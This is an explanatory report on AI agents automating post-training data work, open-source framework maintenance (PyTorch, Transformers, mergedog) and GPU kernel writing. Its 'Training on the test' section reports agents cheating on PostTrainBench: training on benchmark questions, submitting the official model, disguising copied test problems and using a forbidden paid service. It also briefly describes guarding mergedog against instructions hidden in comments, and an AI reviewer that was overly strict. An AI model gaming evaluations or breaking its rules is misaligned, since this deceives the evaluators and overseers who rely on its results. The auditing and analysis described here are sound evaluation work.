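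The ranking of the agents means little because each produced only five to ten usable tasks and the order changed with the subject. Qwen3.8 Max came first on terminal and software work but scored zero on business workflows. The test also had no task writers from Anthropic or Google. Claude Opus 5 served only as analyst and judge, and the test didn't include the newer Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

The cost per usable task includes the agent's failed attempts but not the runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro or the judging. Even at twice the price, these tasks would be far cheaper than expert-written ones, for which a vendor might charge $600 each. But the agents started with a working task, its verifier and six records to study, so AutoDataBench doesn't test whether an agent can replace the expert's specialist knowledge.

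### Why most tasks missed the range

Luo and colleagues read the records of the agents' work and found the same habits in all five. The agents spent most of the session studying the earlier attempts and left making the task difficult until the last few minutes. They tested a draft once, made a large change in response and submitted the result without testing it again. Sometimes an agent added a trap and then, to be fair to the solver, explained it in the instructions, which made the task easy again.

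Some agents didn't have time to do better. One of the original science tasks, about the energy of a quantum magnet, gives the model five hours, so an agent with 45 minutes can't watch a single full attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided this problem by writing an optics task with a 20-minute limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the new task three times, after failing the original all six times.

Chance explains only a little of the loss. A task with a true success rate of 50% has a probability of 1 − (1 + 6 + 1)/64, or 87.5%, of landing in the accepted range, so about one task in eight would be lost even with perfect judgement. With only six attempts, a bad task can also be accepted by chance, with a probability of 26% if its true success rate is 5%.

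When Kimi K3 was given more time (180 minutes per task), its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. On terminal and software work, its weakest subject, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. Judging from the cost figures, it produced about 29 usable tasks out of 48, up from nine. Each usable task cost $12.62, almost the same as before. Kimi K3 also ran at its highest reasoning setting in this version, so the gain may not all come from the extra time.

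### Setting the difficulty automatically

The agents in AutoDataBench had to decide for themselves when to test a draft. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at Meta that writes new questions and must test each one on two models before accepting it. Weco AI's similarly named AutoData is a different system that selects existing documents.

In the first experiment, Kimi K2.6 reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. A small model with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 397 billion each answer the question three times. The system accepts the question if the large model averages at least 0.65 on the rubric, the small model scores below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise, it sends Kimi K2.6 feedback on what went wrong and prompts it to write another question.

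Without this loop, the questions were too easy. The small model averaged 0.677 and the large one 0.696, so the questions hardly separated them. Accepted questions took an average of 6.6 rounds, and the small model scored 0.458 on them while the large one scored 0.772. Early drafts asked for a general summary of the paper, while later ones asked about particular steps or results.

Legal questions had the opposite fault. The small model averaged only 0.159 and often scored zero on all or nearly all of its five attempts. Here the loop used a judge, rather than fixed thresholds, to look at the spread of scores and ask for changes. The small model's average rose to 0.283. The spread between its attempts grew by more than half, which gave reinforcement learning more differences to learn from.

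Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model on both kinds of question, which AutoDataBench leaves out. With 2,800 legal questions from each source, they tested it on PRBench-Legal, a separate benchmark, with GPT-5 as the grader:

| Model | Score on PRBench-Legal |
|---|---|
| Small model before this training | 0.280 |
| Small model trained on questions written without the loop | 0.377 |
| Small model trained on questions from the loop | 0.441 |
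| Large model without this training | 0.404 |

This is good evidence that the loop helps, because the test questions came from elsewhere and GPT-5 was not used in the training. However, the comparison used equal numbers of questions, and the loop needs far more computing per question. The loop may also improve the questions in ways other than difficulty, since it made the legal questions shorter and closer in style to the benchmark's. On a separate set of mathematics and physics problems, the advantage was small, at 51.5% against 51.1%, from a starting score of 50.4%.

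The team also let a program rewrite the instructions for the computer science task. Over 233 rounds, it raised the share of questions that met a similar set of criteria from 62% to 80%. One of its changes was to ban negative points in rubrics, like the 10 points the bank analyst took off for an invented figure, because they were often applied wrongly and lowered the scores of good answers.

Meta's system relies on models much stronger than the one it trains. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that the same model could act as both the weak and strong solver, if it gets more computing time or extra information in the strong role. The leading developers would need something like this because they don't have a much stronger model to rely on. The experiments used a separate large model, so they don't show how well using the same model would work.

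### Improving a dataset over many attempts

A single good task does little for a model, so an agent in charge of training data also has to build a dataset, see what the trained model gets wrong and revise the data. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, tested this with two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and two based on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. (A different Meng led the work on Weco AI's AutoData.)

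Each agent worked on six benchmarks, one at a time, with a nominal limit of 16 hours and $500 of training costs per run. It could use public examples, write new tasks and adjust a few training settings. Each attempt trained a fresh copy of the base model Qwen3.5-35B by supervised fine-tuning. The agent then received scores and records of the model's work, and could try again.

| Benchmark | Before training | Lowest of the four agents | Highest of the four agents |
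|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12% | 33% | 46% (Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% (Sonnet 5) |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0% | 1% | 9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61% | 52% | 65% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30% | 33% | 53% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 1% | 6% | 20% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

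The trained model beat the base model in 20 of the 24 runs and did worse in the other four. These are single runs, and the agents picked their best model using the same tasks that gave the final score, so the results are weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

The agents improved on their first valid attempt in 14 of the 24 runs (58%). On SWE-bench Pro, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol used its failures to build data that taught the model to check its edits and submit them. At one point it added artificial endings to the examples, and the score fell from 8% to 7%. When it took the endings from successful work instead, the score rose to 9%.

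Progress could also be sudden. Sonnet 5's first eight valid datasets for AIME all left the model at 15% or lower, down from 30% before training. The ninth raised its score to 55%.

When the agent carried on after reaching its best score, its final attempt often scored lower. This happened in 18 of 23 such runs (78%), and in the other five the final attempt equalled the earlier best. The 78% makes the later attempts look more harmful than they were, because none could end above the best score. Any higher score would have become the new best.

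Runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts, so if the order of attempts made no difference, the last would be the best by chance in about five of the 24 runs. It was the best in one. This suggests the agents weren't steadily learning from feedback, although an agent that gives up after a few disappointing attempts would produce the same pattern. Most agents also stopped early. The median run lasted 6.6 hours and used $63 of the $500.

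### Who supplied the answers

In all these runs, the agents planned the data, but Claude Opus 4.8 generated the reasoning and worked solutions. Opus 4.8 was much stronger than the model being trained, so part of the improvement is ordinary distillation. When a model improves from 12% to 46% on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's choice of problems may have helped, but many of the skills came from Opus 4.8. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the same model on Opus 4.8's solutions to problems that no agent had chosen.

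The arrangement does make the comparison between agents fairer, because all four had the same help. It also makes the improvement from first to best attempt more informative, because Opus 4.8 was available for both attempts. Better data choices, changes to the training settings and luck probably each explain some of that improvement.

Meng, Du and colleagues also had an agent running on Kimi K2.6 prepare training data for Kimi K2.6 itself, with Opus 4.8 again available to generate solutions. The untrained model solved 33% of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Training on the first dataset that produced a score lowered this to 8%, because the agent's conversion program had dropped the results of the model's commands. After repairs, the score rose to 21%. As a check, the agent then trained the model for a single step on one tiny example. This almost unchanged model scored 22%, the highest of any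 trained version.

Such a small change should have left the score near 33%. With 100 tasks, chance could explain part of the gap, but something in the training or testing set-up may have lowered every trained model's score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether Kimi K2.6 can write its own training data. It still shows that a capable model is harder to improve than a base model, which has more to gain from learning to follow instructions.

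### Post-training from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Each agent got a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no data or starting code. It had to find or write the data, choose a training method and hand in a finished model. There were 28 such jobs, one for each pairing of four small base models with seven benchmarks. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training brings smaller gains.

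In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain came only from format. The untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt.

Newer agents come closer. *TrainExplorer*, a November 2026 paper on an automated post-training method, includes results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B (*TrainExplorer* (2026)).

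| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
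| HumanEval (short programs) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The base model averages 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap to the official version. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 36% on average across all four base models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

Official post-training has the advantage of more compute, since it can take thousands of GPU-hours and the agents had ten. But the agents have the advantage of training a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version is one model that has to handle all seven benchmarks and ordinary conversation. This is probably why agents can win on function calling, where answers have a strict format and narrow practice helps.

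*Singularity-Bench* (2026), also from November, tests newer models. It compares 11 agents with human-built references on six model-development tasks. None beat the human reference on post-training, but the agents running on Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol roughly matched it. All three beat the reference on midtraining, where Opus 5.5 scored 0.319 against the reference's 0.175 and took 97% of its training text from step-by-step reasoning. Five of the other agents did worse than training on an equal mixture of the available data.

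Researchers are also training agents to do this kind of work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to build large numbers of post-training exercises. Records of agents doing these exercises then serve as training data for the model an agent runs on.

All these tests are small compared with commercial post-training. OpenRSI, a research group working with several American universities, is preparing a larger test in which an agent writes reinforcement learning tasks in five subjects for a model with 122 billion parameters. One run would take 20,864 H100-hours, about 2,000 times PostTrainBench's limit, and cost about $42,000 at $2 per H100-hour.

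### Training on the test

Agents that search the internet for data can find the benchmark itself. PostTrainBench forbids training on test questions, and Rank and colleagues had a language model audit every run for violations. In one group of agents, it raised 23 flags against five of them. A flagged run gets the untrained model's score, so only cheating that the auditor missed could inflate the results.

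Some of the violations were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official version instead. Others were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from HumanEval and changed only the function names, adding "_custom" to each.

In one run, an agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. By the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. The researchers think the rule was no longer in the text available to the model.

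Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference.

Cheating can also be hard to define. In some flagged runs, Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote new examples aimed at those failures. A data team does much the same when it studies a model's mistakes and orders tasks to correct them, but a careful team then measures the result on questions that nobody used to write the data.

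## Maintaining PyTorch and other frameworks

The agents that selected and wrote training data all relied on software that other people maintain. Coding agents can now change that software too, and they produce changes much faster than maintainers can check them.

### Who runs the main projects

PyTorch began at Meta. Google created JAX and still leads its development. Hugging Face employs the core team of Transformers, a library with code for running and training hundreds of published models. vLLM, which runs trained models for many users at once, has a broader group of contributors. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* counts vLLM contributors from 2,603 organisations, but doesn't show how much of the work each company does.

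PyTorch has published the most about how it makes decisions. Anyone can report a bug or send a change. Under its governance rules, module maintainers each look after one part of the code, such as distributed training, and core maintainers oversee them and set the project's direction. A lead core maintainer decides whatever the others can't settle. Core maintainers have the final word on technical questions and keep the position if they change employers, according to a PyTorch post welcoming two new ones.

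People earn these positions through past work. Under PyTorch's rules, a person needs six accepted changes to the build and testing code, at least one of them from the past six months, to join the maintainers of that part. Current maintainers then vote, and any of them can object.

Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, was its lead core maintainer for years. The list of maintainers that PyTorch (2019) kept until April 2026 gave his title as "BDFL", programmers' shorthand for "benevolent dictator for life". The newer list (PyTorch, 2026) no longer uses that title. In his farewell note, *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) counts management, documentation, releases and fixing bugs among his jobs. He is now chief technology officer of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, The Next Web (2026) reports. The core maintainers chose Alban Desmaison to succeed him on 2 May 2026, according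 to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*.

Many of the maintainers on the same list are emeritus, meaning they have stepped back. The distributed training module has nine active maintainers and 11 emeritus ones. Some modules, including those for sparse matrices and Fourier transforms, have only emeritus maintainers. If a bug turns up in one of these, someone else has to work out why the code was written that way.

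### Who pays, and how much Meta does

In 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) to keep business decisions separate from technical ones. Companies pay for membership, and the top tier, Platinum, includes a seat on the governing board, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*. A board seat doesn't give a company the right to approve code.

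The PyTorch Foundation had 33 members in February 2026, according to its *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026). In September, Alibaba Cloud and the chip company Cambricon joined Huawei as Platinum members. Nine more organisations joined in October, including Nebius, Nscale and Shopify as Platinum members, according to PyTorch's *Announcements*. The foundation now also hosts vLLM and four other projects.

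Counts of PyTorch's contributors vary widely. The Linux Foundation counts 39,981 from 5,666 organisations, presumably including people who once reported a bug or left a comment. Version 2.14, released in September 2026, contains 2,995 commits (individual saved changes) from 487 people, according to PyTorch (2026). The figure of 487 is a better guide to how many people write the code.

There is no reliable published figure for Meta's share of the work. The best substitute is the list of people whom PyTorch credits for the main changes in version 2.14. It names an employer for 45 of them:

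| Employer | People credited |
|---|---|
| Meta | 18 |
| Nvidia | 6 |
| Intel | 5 |
| AMD | 4 |
| Nine other organisations | 12 |

That puts Meta at 40%, well ahead of any other company. The chip makers' engineers worked mostly on support for their own hardware. The list covers only the changes chosen for the announcement, leaves out several people whose employer isn't given, and doesn't credit reviewers, so Meta's true share could be well above or below 40%.

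Meta has less control over the top positions than it used to. When Desmaison became a core maintainer, five of the seven worked at Meta. One of the five, Nikita Shulga, now works at Thinking Machines Lab and still contributes to PyTorch.

### From a bug report to a release

A fix for a framework goes through several stages, and some of them need much wider knowledge than others.

| Stage | What happens | Does it need knowledge of the whole system? |
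|---|---|---|
| Triage | A maintainer judges how urgent the report is and which module it concerns | Yes, because a fault in one layer often shows up in another |
| Reproduction | Someone writes a short program that shows the fault | Usually not, but it may need particular hardware |
| Patch | Someone changes the code and adds a test | Sometimes |
| Review | A maintainer decides whether to accept the change | Yes |
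| Testing | Machines build and test the change on many systems | Only when a failure is hard to explain |
| Release | Maintainers decide what users get by default | Yes |
| Reversal | Maintainers take out a change that caused trouble | Yes, if the damage is far from the change |

Version 2.14, for example, fixed a slowdown on Apple computers. When a model generates text, it processes one new token at a time, so the table X in the multiplication Y = XW has a single row instead of thousands. On Apple's chips, PyTorch did not use its fast method for tables of this shape, so the multiplication ran 8.5 times slower than it should have in two common number formats.

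A user would notice only that the model was producing text slowly. The cause could be in the model's own code, the compiler, the multiplication function or Apple's graphics software, so whoever sorts the report needs to know how they fit together. Labels record the result of this sorting. *Weekly Project News* describes a report about a broken link in PyTorch's documentation that was labeled "high priority", "triaged", "docs" and "regression", which means that something that used to work no longer does.

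A coding agent with access to an Apple computer could reproduce the slowdown with a few lines of code that time the multiplication with one row and with many. The patch was narrow. Giovanni Versiglioni, at Apple, corrected the choice of method, and Irakli Salia, at Hugging Face, wrote new kernels for multiplying a single row.

A reviewer also has to consider whether the new kernels give correct answers for every shape and number format, whether a model can still train through them, and whether a compiled model uses them too. Mistakes of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. The same release fixed another operation on Apple's chips that could silently give wrong results for complex numbers because nobody had added a check for them.

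Next, PyTorch's continuous integration (CI) system builds the changed code and runs the tests. Version 2.14 supports three versions of Nvidia's software, two of AMD's, Intel and Apple chips, Windows, macOS and Linux, and six versions of Python. In PyTorch Foundation (2026), a review of 2025, Luca Antiga, who chairs the foundation's technical council, says CI costs more than $1.5 million a month. Meta and Amazon's cloud business pay the most. At that rate, two months of testing cost more than the $2.75 million of chip time for Olmo 3. If version 2.14 took about eight weeks, as the next version did, testing cost roughly $900 per commit, including tests on changes that maintainers rejected.

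A change can pass all of this and still cause trouble. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, counts 18,337 PyTorch pull requests labeled "Merged" and 2,403 labeled "Reverted", or about 13 reversals for every 100 merges. The ratio is rough because the labels may not cover the same years and maintainers can restore a reverted change after someone fixes it.

Some changes are reverted because they break private software at Meta. An outside contributor can't see that software and gets only the part of the error message that Meta can share, so they have to guess what went wrong, however well they know PyTorch.

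Maintainers plan in advance how to reverse riskier changes. Version 2.14 included a rewritten system for moving data between Nvidia chips, but users had to turn it on. Version 2.15 made it the default and kept a setting that restores the old one.

Preparing a release also takes work. People from Amazon, Meta and the Linux Foundation helped with the announcement of PyTorch 2.14. In the discussion below it, one participant on the PyTorch forum wrote that most of the work on testing and builds is "invisible by the time the binaries land".

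### What agents sent to Transformers

In March 2026, a Transformers maintainer posted a screenshot of the project's pull requests, many labeled "Code agent slop", and told colleagues, "I think we need to do something drastic." Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes what the company's staff found when they investigated.

One study examined 772 pull requests that coding agents submitted between June 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified them based on their titles and descriptions. About 42% added features, such as support for a new model, 39% fixed defects, and 13% changed documentation, mostly by translating it. The rest were small chores.

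The rate rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. The true number was probably higher, because 167 a month is fewer than six a day, and the maintainers were receiving more pull requests each day than they could review, most of them from agents.

One issue asked for the same mechanical change in the code for many different models. In response, 39 people sent nearly identical pull requests, each changing a different model's file. One pull request could have covered all of them, but a maintainer had to make the same judgement 39 times. In other cases, people duplicated each other's work outright, and ten or twenty attempts at the same fix could arrive within hours of someone reporting a visible bug.

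Most of the changes were incomplete or wrong, but they often pointed to real faults. For example, 28 dealt with faults in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Many senders were students or junior developers who wanted to help but couldn't tell whether the agent's work was correct. Hugging Face considered blocking new accounts but decided against it because that would also keep out first-time contributors. Clearer rules for contributors reduced the problem considerably.

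The staff also built tools that group similar pull requests, and had agents combine each group. In one batch, an agent merged six fixes one at a time and ran checks after each. In another, it skipped one change because the code had since changed, and undid another after a check failed. The combined versions were usually better than any single submission. But running a quality filter on every new pull request used up the team's AI subscriptions within hours, and a person still had to review the results.

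### A test too small to find most damage

Hugging Face then tried an extreme version of this. On a separate copy of Transformers, agents attempted to merge every open pull request. To see whether this had broken anything, the staff ran three small models on three benchmarks, using both the original and the merged copy. All nine scores were the same on both:

| Benchmark | SmolLM2, 135M parameters | SmolLM2, 360M | Qwen3, 600M |
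|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0% | 30% | 15% |

Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each benchmark had only 20 questions. In that case the models gave 180 answers and got 29 right. Suppose the merged changes had introduced a fault that turned each right answer wrong with a probability of 5%. The chance that all 29 would survive is

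0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23

So even a fault that large would leave the scores unchanged almost a quarter of the time. If the probability were 2%, the fault would go unnoticed more than half the time.

The two zeros are also suspicious. ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with about four options per question, so guessing should score around 25%. The smallest model probably wasn't giving its answers in the required format. A score of zero can't fall, so these two results couldn't have shown any damage.

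The three models tested were also a poor match for the changes. They handle only text and come from two families, while many of the pull requests concerned models that weren't tested. Hugging Face acknowledges that the changes may have affected code the benchmarks don't use, and plans to compare the results of the full test suite. Its statement that "nothing broke" is still too strong, because the test shows only that the merged copy could load three models and run them about as well as before.

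### How much open-source code agents write

Published estimates of AI's share of open-source code range from under 1% to 21%. All depend on markers, such as a line in a commit that names Claude as co-author, or an account that belongs to an agent. Code that a person pastes from a chatbot without disclosing it counts as human work.

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* reports the lowest figure. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, examined about 24,000 commits to 15 important infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026 and found AI markers on only dozens of them. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers pull requests to a million projects that a security foundation considers critical. The share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* sampled pull requests from all of public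 GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found AI markers on 21% at the end of October 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share with an AI marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Commits in 15 infrastructure projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| AI World | Pull requests to a million "critical" projects | May 2026 | 10% |
| Amplifying | Sample of pull requests on public GitHub | End of October 2026 | 21% |

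These figures can all be right, because a pull request is a proposal, while the commits RedMonk counted are already part of a project. Suppose a project gets 100 pull requests, 20 of them with AI markers, and accepts five of those 20 and 60 of the other 80. Agents then account for 20% of the proposals but only 5 of the 65 accepted, or 8%. Their share of commits can be smaller still, because long-standing maintainers may write many commits themselves, and markers can disappear when a maintainer combines several commits into one.

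The projects also differ. RedMonk favoured older projects in C, and almost half of its 15 had no marked commits. Public GitHub contains vast numbers of personal projects whose owners accept whatever their own agents write. Amplifying's figures are weak evidence of this. Claude Code accounts for nearly all of the marked pull requests, and it is used as much at weekends as on weekdays. Use of GitHub's Copilot agent, which is probably more common at companies, falls by 22% at weekends. The count for Claude Code is an estimate, so the 21% is also an estimate.

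Timing explains some of the gap too, since the share in AI World's data grew fivefold in seven months.

AI World also found that the ratio of rejected to accepted pull requests had fallen, which seems to contradict the experience at Transformers. The results probably differ because Transformers gets changes from strangers, while many of the million projects get them mainly from their own developers.

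These sources show that agents write a growing share of proposed changes. For established infrastructure, they give only a minimum for how much agent-written work maintainers accept. None gives a figure for PyTorch or measures how much effort AI saved, and none covers private code inside AI companies.

### PyTorch's rules for AI-written code

"Today, many PRs [pull requests] to PyTorch are AI-authored," writes Edward Yang, a core maintainer at Meta. *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026* (Yang, 2026) sets out rules based on discussions among the people who work on PyTorch's compiler. Some rules describe what team members already did, and others are what Yang wants everyone to do.

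Anyone who submits a change to PyTorch's main repository must read every line and take responsibility for it, even if an agent wrote all of it. Yang's reason is that many people rely on PyTorch, so the team has a duty to give them code that is correct, understandable and maintainable. But agents now write code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. Suppose a fix takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and a maintainer has ten hours a week for reviews. An agent that writes the fix in minutes saves most of the author's four hours, but the maintainer can still review only ten fixes a week.

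Several of the rules therefore move work from the reviewer to the author. An author should explain in what order to read a large change and keep cosmetic edits separate from ones that affect behaviour. Agents may correct small points that a reviewer raises, but the author must check that they did. A person must answer the reviewer's questions. Reviewers should first put simple questions to an AI model, and may edit the code directly if the author agrees.

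Anyone who wants to use many agents at once, for example to clear a backlog of minor bugs, first needs the maintainers to agree that the fixes as a whole are worth the time they will spend checking them. The operator does the first review and improves the agents' instructions. The 39 near-identical changes to Transformers were submitted without the maintainers' prior agreement.

### Which parts of review software can do

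Yang also lists tools the team planned to build. One would copy RADAR, a Meta system that estimates how risky a change is and automatically approves the safe ones. The PyTorch version would work only for maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files being changed. It would save them from waiting for a colleague to confirm an easy change, but it wouldn't help with a pull request from a stranger.

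An AI checker would look for specific problems that a tired reviewer might miss. For example, it could flag a change that adds a new public function, which PyTorch would have to support for years, or one that makes the CPU wait for data from the GPU, which slows the program. Each module's maintainers could write their own list of problems to check for. Yang stresses that the checker would not replace human review.

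Another tool deals with changes to PyTorch that are reversed because they break Meta's private code. An agent would write a small public program that works without the change and fails with it, and a further check would make sure the program reveals no secrets. The contributor could then see the fault, and PyTorch would gain a test to catch it in future changes.

At the same time, Yang wants to give people who know a module well more say over it. A change to the module would have to wait until they had reviewed it or a time limit had passed. Yang accepts that this would slow some changes, because few people know how all the code in a module works.

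AI models already comment on PyTorch changes, but their judgement of which problems matter needs correcting. According to PyTorch's *AI Agents*, Yang wrote in October 2026 that Claude was "overly aggressive as a code reviewer" and gave it rules for deciding when a problem should hold up a change. For instance, if a reviewer notices a fault that the change didn't cause, Yang's rule is to fix it separately. Other problems may never occur in practice, or may matter too little to justify a complicated repair. Telling these cases apart often requires knowing how the rest of PyTorch uses the code.

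### mergedog, from approval to merge

Maintainers spend much of their time on a change after deciding to accept it. Tests take hours and fail for unrelated reasons, so someone has to come back and check the results. Yang used AI to write a program that takes over this stage. The article *mergedog*, which Claude drafted and Yang edited, explains how the program works.

A maintainer first reads and approves a pull request. A program called mergedog then starts the tests. If some fail, it has Claude read the results and either fix the code or conclude that the failures are unrelated to the change. Once the tests pass, mergedog brings the change up to date with the main code if it is more than a week behind, then runs a larger set of tests. When those pass, it posts a summary of what Claude did and waits for a person to give the merge command.

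On one pull request, seven tests failed. Claude found that three had lost their network connection, one had run for more than 30 minutes, and three had hit a fault that was also appearing elsewhere. None of the failures involved the files in the change. Yang looked over this explanation, agreed with it and merged the change anyway.

Another pull request had real faults. An example in the documentation crashed under a new version of Python, and one line broke PyTorch's formatting rules. Claude corrected two files in about four minutes while Yang was away from his computer. Sending the pull request back to its author could have added days.

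The set-up also has to guard against attacks, because the test machines run whatever code they receive. An attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add something malicious, or hide instructions to Claude in a comment. So mergedog trusts only the exact code and visible text that the maintainer approved. If anyone else adds to either later, mergedog stops.

Claude's own fixes are trusted to run on the test machines before anyone has read them. A person has to give the final command, and under PyTorch's rules somebody should have read every line by then. A busy maintainer who sees only a summary and a row of passed tests may be tempted to skip the reading.

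The two cases show that little of the work at this stage needs a maintainer's knowledge. Yang calls them representative but doesn't report how often Claude misjudged a failure, so we can't tell from them how reliable mergedog is. Yang usually runs many copies of mergedog at once, each looking after one pull request. This leaves more time for reviews, though a maintainer must still approve every change before mergedog can start.

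### Where code can go unread

PyTorch doesn't accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main repository. The team allows experiments with such code in separate repositories, where a mistake affects fewer people and new versions can be released quickly. Agents can build things there that nobody would have had time to write by hand. Outside the PyTorch team, agents have written an entire experimental framework called VibeTensor.

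Even in PyTorch's experiments, someone trustworthy has to own the code. The owner must understand and guide the design rather than ask the agent for one feature after another, but doesn't need to read every line. An AI review has to check the code for security problems and missing tests. The code must also sit behind a human-designed interface, so that the team could rewrite all of it from scratch without affecting anything else.

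Yang describes one way that unread code might enter PyTorch itself, although the team hasn't tried it yet. People would review a verifier, a short program that rejects any wrong result, instead of the code, however much of it the agents wrote. This only works where a program can recognise a wrong answer. Kernels are a promising place to start, because a program can compare a new kernel's output with the output of a slower, trusted one.

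## GPU kernels and frameworks written by AI

A program can check a kernel, so an agent can work on one for days without anyone reading its attempts. By late 2026, agents working this way had beaten the best human-written kernels for many operations, including some that had taken experts months. In most tests, the gains for whole models were much smaller. Agents also wrote an entire framework, which trained small models but took about two to six times as long as PyTorch.

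### Why kernels suit automated search

A program can compare a new kernel's output with that of the slower one it replaces, and it can time both kernels. Building and timing a kernel often takes minutes at most, while testing a new data policy takes a whole training run.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which an engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the target speed, and a language model writes candidate kernels. A program compiles each candidate, checks its output against PyTorch's and measures its speed. Other tools identify why a kernel is slow, for example because it spends most of its time waiting for memory. The language model uses these results to write the next candidates, and a search can test hundreds of them. Meta says this takes hours instead of the weeks its experts needed.

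Companies also need more kernels than experts can write. A kernel tuned for one chip may run badly on the next, and Meta has planned four generations of its MTIA chip in two years. The best design also changes with the model and the size of its tables. Five chips, 20 models and 30 operations would make 3,000 combinations.

### Saving a trip to memory

Many speed-ups come from moving less data. The table Y from the earlier multiplication, Y = XW, has 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 33.6 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 67 megabytes. Suppose the model multiplies every number in Y by a constant and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With a separate kernel for each step, the chip reads and writes the whole table twice. A merged, or fused, kernel reads each number once, does both steps in fast memory and writes only the final result.

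| | Read | Written | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kernels | 134 MB | 134 MB | 268 MB |
| One fused kernel | 67 MB | 67 MB | 134 MB |

On a chip that moves 3 terabytes a second, the two kernels together take at least 89 microseconds, and the fused kernel takes at least 45. Both versions do the same arithmetic, which takes far less time than moving the data.

Fusion helps less when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, calculate the shortest possible running time of a kernel as

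T = max(F / P, M / β)

where F is the number of arithmetic operations, P is how many the chip can do per second, M is the number of bytes moved and β is how many bytes the memory can move per second. A kernel is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is.

The multiplication that produces Y takes 275 billion operations, or 275 microseconds at 1,000 trillion operations a second. Reading X and W and writing Y moves 168 MB, which takes only 56 microseconds, so the multiplication is compute-bound. Running ReLU afterwards as a separate kernel would bring the total to 320 microseconds. Fusing it into the multiplication saves 45 microseconds, or 14%.

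An agent that fuses whatever it can may therefore miss the main cause of slow code. *KernelClaw* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that had to speed up a large matrix multiplication followed by several simple steps. The model fused the multiplication with the first few steps, but wrote the multiplication as a plain loop that repeatedly accessed slow memory. The result ran at 0.032 times the original speed, and more rounds of similar fusions didn't help. When the researchers' system steered the model towards a fast multiplication routine from Nvidia's library, with light fusion of the later steps, the code ran at 7.68 times the original speed.

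FlashAttention, published in 2022, is the best-known human-written example of saving memory traffic. Attention lets a language model relate each token to the others by calculating a score for every pair. For 8,192 tokens that makes 67 million scores, or 134 MB at two bytes each, and a model does this many times in every layer. FlashAttention calculates the scores in small tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. Memory traffic then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, which made attention two to four times faster, according to *AutoKernel* (2026). Experts have since redesigned FlashAttention for each new generation of Nvidia chips.

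### From KernelBench to record attention kernels

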